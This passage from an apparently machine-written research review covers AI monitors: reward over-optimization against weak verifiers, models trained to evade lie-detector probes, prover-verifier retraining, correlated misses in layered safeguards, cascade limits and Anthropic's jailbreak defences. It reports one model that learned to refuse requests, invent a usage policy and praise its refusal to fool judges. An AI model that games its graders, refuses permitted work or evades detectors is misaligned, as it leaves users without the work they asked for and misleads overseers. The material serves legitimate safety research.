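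At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The share of these items that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. Models being trained with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as one with 7 billion, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

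### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a much smaller monitor, a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

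The labels simulate raters who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The formula that turns points into choices gives a 73% chance that raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth and a 12% chance that they prefer a detected lie to the truth (the paper's text gives 5% for detected lies).

How often the trained model lied depended on the share of lies that the detector caught. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each question, the model lied in 93% of its answers when the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when it caught 95%. The change was abrupt, at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%. Under DPO, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't try new ones, the share of answers that were lies rose gradually as detection got worse and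 stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The points show that the first model had learned to evade the detector, not just to lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever t is above a third. At 57% detection, lying earns more than honesty only if the model has learned which lies the detector misses.

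Keeping the model close to a reference model also helped. GRPO penalizes the model for departing from the reference model, which in this case rarely lied. When the detection rate was about 70% and the penalty was weak, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, the share of lies fell towards zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detection rate was about 90%.

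An undetected lie still earned the most points, so a high detection rate did not remove the incentive to lie. It produced honesty largely because the training data then contained too few undetected lies to show what they had in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact points for each answer, it could learn more from the same data, and GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce honesty. A more capable model that learns from fewer examples might also find a way around a detector that worked in these experiments. Tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were too noisy to show a trend.

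None of these differences came from the probe's capacity. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, so a developer could move it across the change just by accepting more false alarms. The same design was also more accurate on larger language models, with an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters and 0.995 at 70 billion.

The detector always read the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only through its choice of words. Training directly on the output of a probe that reads the model's own activations could also teach the model to represent deception differently. In the run with 57% detection, many lies scored just below the threshold but well above honest answers, so a separate check with a lower threshold could still have caught them.

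### Retraining a small verifier

A developer can also update the monitor as the model learns to exploit it. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts that if training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score will be βd log k higher than with a single stage. Since β is larger for small proxies, they should gain the most. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing returns.

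*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that retraining can make a small monitor harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues paired a small verifier with a larger prover, both from the GPT-4 family, on school arithmetic problems with known answers. In each round, they trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. In each later round, they restarted the verifier's training and included solutions from all the earlier provers.

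To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool them and counted the training steps each needed to succeed. This number generally rose from round to round. After the first round, none of three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Two of the attacks worked until the fifth round against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

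A small verifier can become much harder to fool without gaining parameters, but within this range the larger ones were more robust and needed fewer rounds. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings may also explain the result. If they are right, a monitor has an advantage in being smaller than the model it watches, provided it can still do its task.

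The method needs correct answers to train on, because otherwise the verifier cannot learn which convincing solutions were wrong. Such answers are available for school arithmetic but not for many monitoring tasks. The three attacks also don't cover everything a prover might try.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier can check them. In the paper's experiments, this made solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy.

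### Whether a larger monitor removes the problem

A larger monitor mostly delays over-optimization. In the best-of-n formula, the curve eventually turns down for any β above zero. A delay may be enough, because the developer can stop training before the peak. But the developer has to know when to stop, and the score from the monitor used in training cannot show this. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even when the stronger judges' scores had peaked long before.

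The more accurate verifier showed no such peak during the run, but judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points but became less accurate and less concise. A better verifier applies the checklist more faithfully, but it can't make up for something important that the checklist leaves out.

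An outside judge can also be wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-billion-parameter gold judge to train smaller judges. Models trained against non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. A model trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning earned very high gold scores, so this small judge appeared to have withstood training.

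When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add an assessment praising the refusal. This fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Training against the small judge had exposed a weakness that much stronger judges shared. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of real improvement only if the gold judge does not share the training monitor's mistakes.

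## Several small checkers together

Liu and colleagues' small judge shared a weakness with two much stronger judges. Such overlaps matter for the argument that several small monitors can be safe together even if an attacker can fool any one of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) presents this reasoning through the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes but another layer usually covers them. Whether this works depends on how often the monitors miss the same attacks.

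### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose two checkers examine every input, and the system blocks the input if either one flags it. An attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates equal p, this becomes p² + ρp(1 − p). Two checkers that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second checker misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first.

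A second checker also adds false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless inputs, the pair flags 1.99% when the false alarms are independent and about 1.5% when their correlation is 0.5. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single checker that has the same total false alarm rate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checkers missed the same actions, using 560 examples of actions that an AI agent's safeguards should block. Two language model judges from the same company each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also paired one of these judges with a list of 174 text patterns, which missed 13.4% by itself. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

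A very small checker can complement a large one better than another large one does. The pattern list has no trained parameters, but when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, it caught 17 to 28 of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed, depending on the panel. A fourth judge caught at most 13. A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a panel. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions by itself, caught two or three of the actions that each panel had missed, while extra rules that cut the main list's own misses by a fifth caught none of them.

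Yang's data are too few to show that the list and the judges err independently. The list also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection its rules did not cover, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them all.

### Why an average correlation overstates safety

A correlation is an average over some collection of attacks, but an attacker does not pick attacks at random. The joint miss rate of 5.5% could mean that both checkers always miss the same 5.3% of attacks and each independently misses 5% of the rest. An attacker who uses only attacks from that 5.3% succeeds every time. Adding a third checker that also misses all of those attacks lowers the average joint miss rate only to about 5.3%.

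An attacker can still fool two checkers whose errors are independent. If each checker always gives the same verdict on the same input, the 1% that both miss is a fixed set of inputs. Someone who tries attacks at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find one of them, compared with about 18 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A successful attack may then work again, and an attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts.

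Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that engineers who estimate how often redundant components fail together assume that the demands on those components follow a fixed distribution. But an attacker can choose the distribution, so a correlation measured under one attack may not hold under the next.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Separately built systems often fail together even without an attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also describes a newer study of programs written by language models, in which a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

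Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. They also found that language model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

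*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies.

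These results partly favour small checkers. Kim and colleagues also found that models of similar size make more similar mistakes, so a small and a large model may overlap less than two large ones. But a small model usually makes more mistakes, which can cancel the benefit. For example, if two strong checkers each miss 5% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same case 3.1% of the time. If a checker that misses 30% replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.2, that rate rises to 3.5%.

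How a system combines its checkers' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A monitoring system can avoid this loss by blocking anything that any checker flags, but then a false alarm from one checker is enough to block something harmless.

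### Probes beside text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues provide the main evidence that a probe and a text classifier complement each other. They compared how different monitors ranked the exchanges in their recorded attacks by how suspicious they were. Two text classifiers' rankings correlated more with each other than the probe's ranking did with that of the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped substantially more attacks than either monitor alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

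Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test attacks, which inflates the result. But equal weights worked almost as well, so this probably explains little of the gain. A larger concern is that the correlation between two monitors' rankings doesn't measure how often they miss the same attacks. Two monitors can rank thousands of exchanges that both flag in different orders and still miss the same few attacks.

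*Activation Monitoring*, the 2024 workshop paper that found probes more robust than text classifiers, also reports that the two kinds of monitor make uncorrelated errors. This is a stronger finding than a lower correlation, but it is also an average over particular test data.

Neither result shows that the probe's small size makes its errors different, since the probe also reads the protected model's activations and the text classifiers do not.

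### When the attacker faces the whole set

Researchers first studied this problem with images. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combinations of weak defences and defeated all of them with small changes to the images. One combination flagged an image if any of three detectors did. Fooling the image classifier alone took an average change of length 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small to see. Images designed to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

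*ATHENA* (2020) later argued for using many more defences. Each weak defence transforms the image differently and then classifies it, and the system combines the predictions, for example by majority vote. No two or three transformations worked against every attack, but *ATHENA* suggests that many diverse ones can make up for each other's failures. By the earlier arithmetic, adding defences helps only if they do not share the blind spot.

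Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the idea on language models with seven safeguards, including two linear probes and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They ran attacks designed against each safeguard and each combination, using 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training. Attacks succeeded 73% of the time against one probe alone and 75% against the other. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted 55% for the pair, but 75% of attacks on the pair succeeded. None of the four pairs they attacked was safer than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

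Combining the six safeguards other than the guard model did help, lowering the attackers' success rate to 57%, from 65% against the best of the six alone. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six separately, only 47% of attempts beat every one, so separate tests overstated the benefit of combining them. Separate tests also overstated the benefit for a model with stronger safety training, where they predicted a success rate of 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%.

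Adding the guard model on Vicuna lowered the attack success rate to 2%, but the guard model alone had already lowered it to 3%, so this one comparatively large monitor accounted for nearly all of the protection. It was less effective when a language model rewrote the requests. In that attack, 19% got past the guard model, even though the attack used about a thirtieth as many attempts. The full set of seven also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while Vicuna alone refused 8.

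### The limit on a cascade

Running every checker on every input is expensive, so developers often arrange them in a cascade, where a cheap checker decides which inputs a costlier one sees. The share of attacks that the system catches is

share passed on by the first stage × share of those that the second stage catches

A small first stage caps the whole system's detection rate. If it forwards 95% of attacks to the second stage, the system can catch at most 95%, however good the second stage is.

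An attacker also needs to fool only one stage, which reverses the effect of correlation. The table shows this for two checkers that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Correlation of misses | Attacks missed if either checker can block | Attacks missed in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Independent errors help when both checkers examine everything, but they hurt in a cascade, because the second stage never receives the attacks it would have caught but the first stage missed.

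Developers reduce this problem by setting the first stage's threshold low, so that it catches more at the expense of more false alarms, as with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. A flag from the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so false alarms use extra computation but do not annoy users.

The first stage can also have an easier task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that only decides whether a text is about biology, then uses a more compute-intensive monitor to look for harm. To get past the first stage, an attacker has to hide the topic as well as the harmful purpose.

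### Anthropic's combined system

Anthropic's system uses both a cascade and a combination of scores. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%. Because the probe could flag about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refused, its task was much easier than if it had to decide alone.

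The classifier can correct the probe only on exchanges that the probe escalates. Even then, a confident mistake by the classifier can cancel a correct warning from the probe. If the final threshold were 0, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −5 would give a combined score of −0.6, and the exchange would pass.

A cascade of this kind stopped more of the recorded attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the cost. So the probe's cap did little harm there, but none of those attackers were trying to stay below the probe's threshold.

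In a harder test, Anthropic offered live attackers rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. The attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. Attackers had found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small language model instead of a probe.

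The new system's rate is lower, at 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts compared with 0.009, but too few vulnerabilities were found to show an improvement. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities, and if discoveries were independent, there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate of Anthropic's oldest system, where the expected number is 3.7, that chance would be about 12%. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which makes the comparison even less certain.

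Nobody in this test found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one in the earlier cascade's reward programme either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failure to find one within such a programme is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

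The counts also measure the whole system rather than the probe alone, because Claude's own safety training or the combined score could have blocked an attack. The test supports the more modest conclusion that replacing the small language model with a probe cut computation about eightfold without a detectable loss of robustness.

Anthropic has since added further layers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique, which Anthropic already knew about, in over 99% of cases. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe another layer, in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. Since June 2026, this layer has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so those methods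 shared a blind spot. This layer uses the full large model, but it needs little extra compute because it reuses earlier computation.

Checkers that make independent errors can still fail together for reasons unrelated to what they learned, such as a mistake that switches them all off. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around the classifiers could create effective jailbreaks. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running for one group of users.
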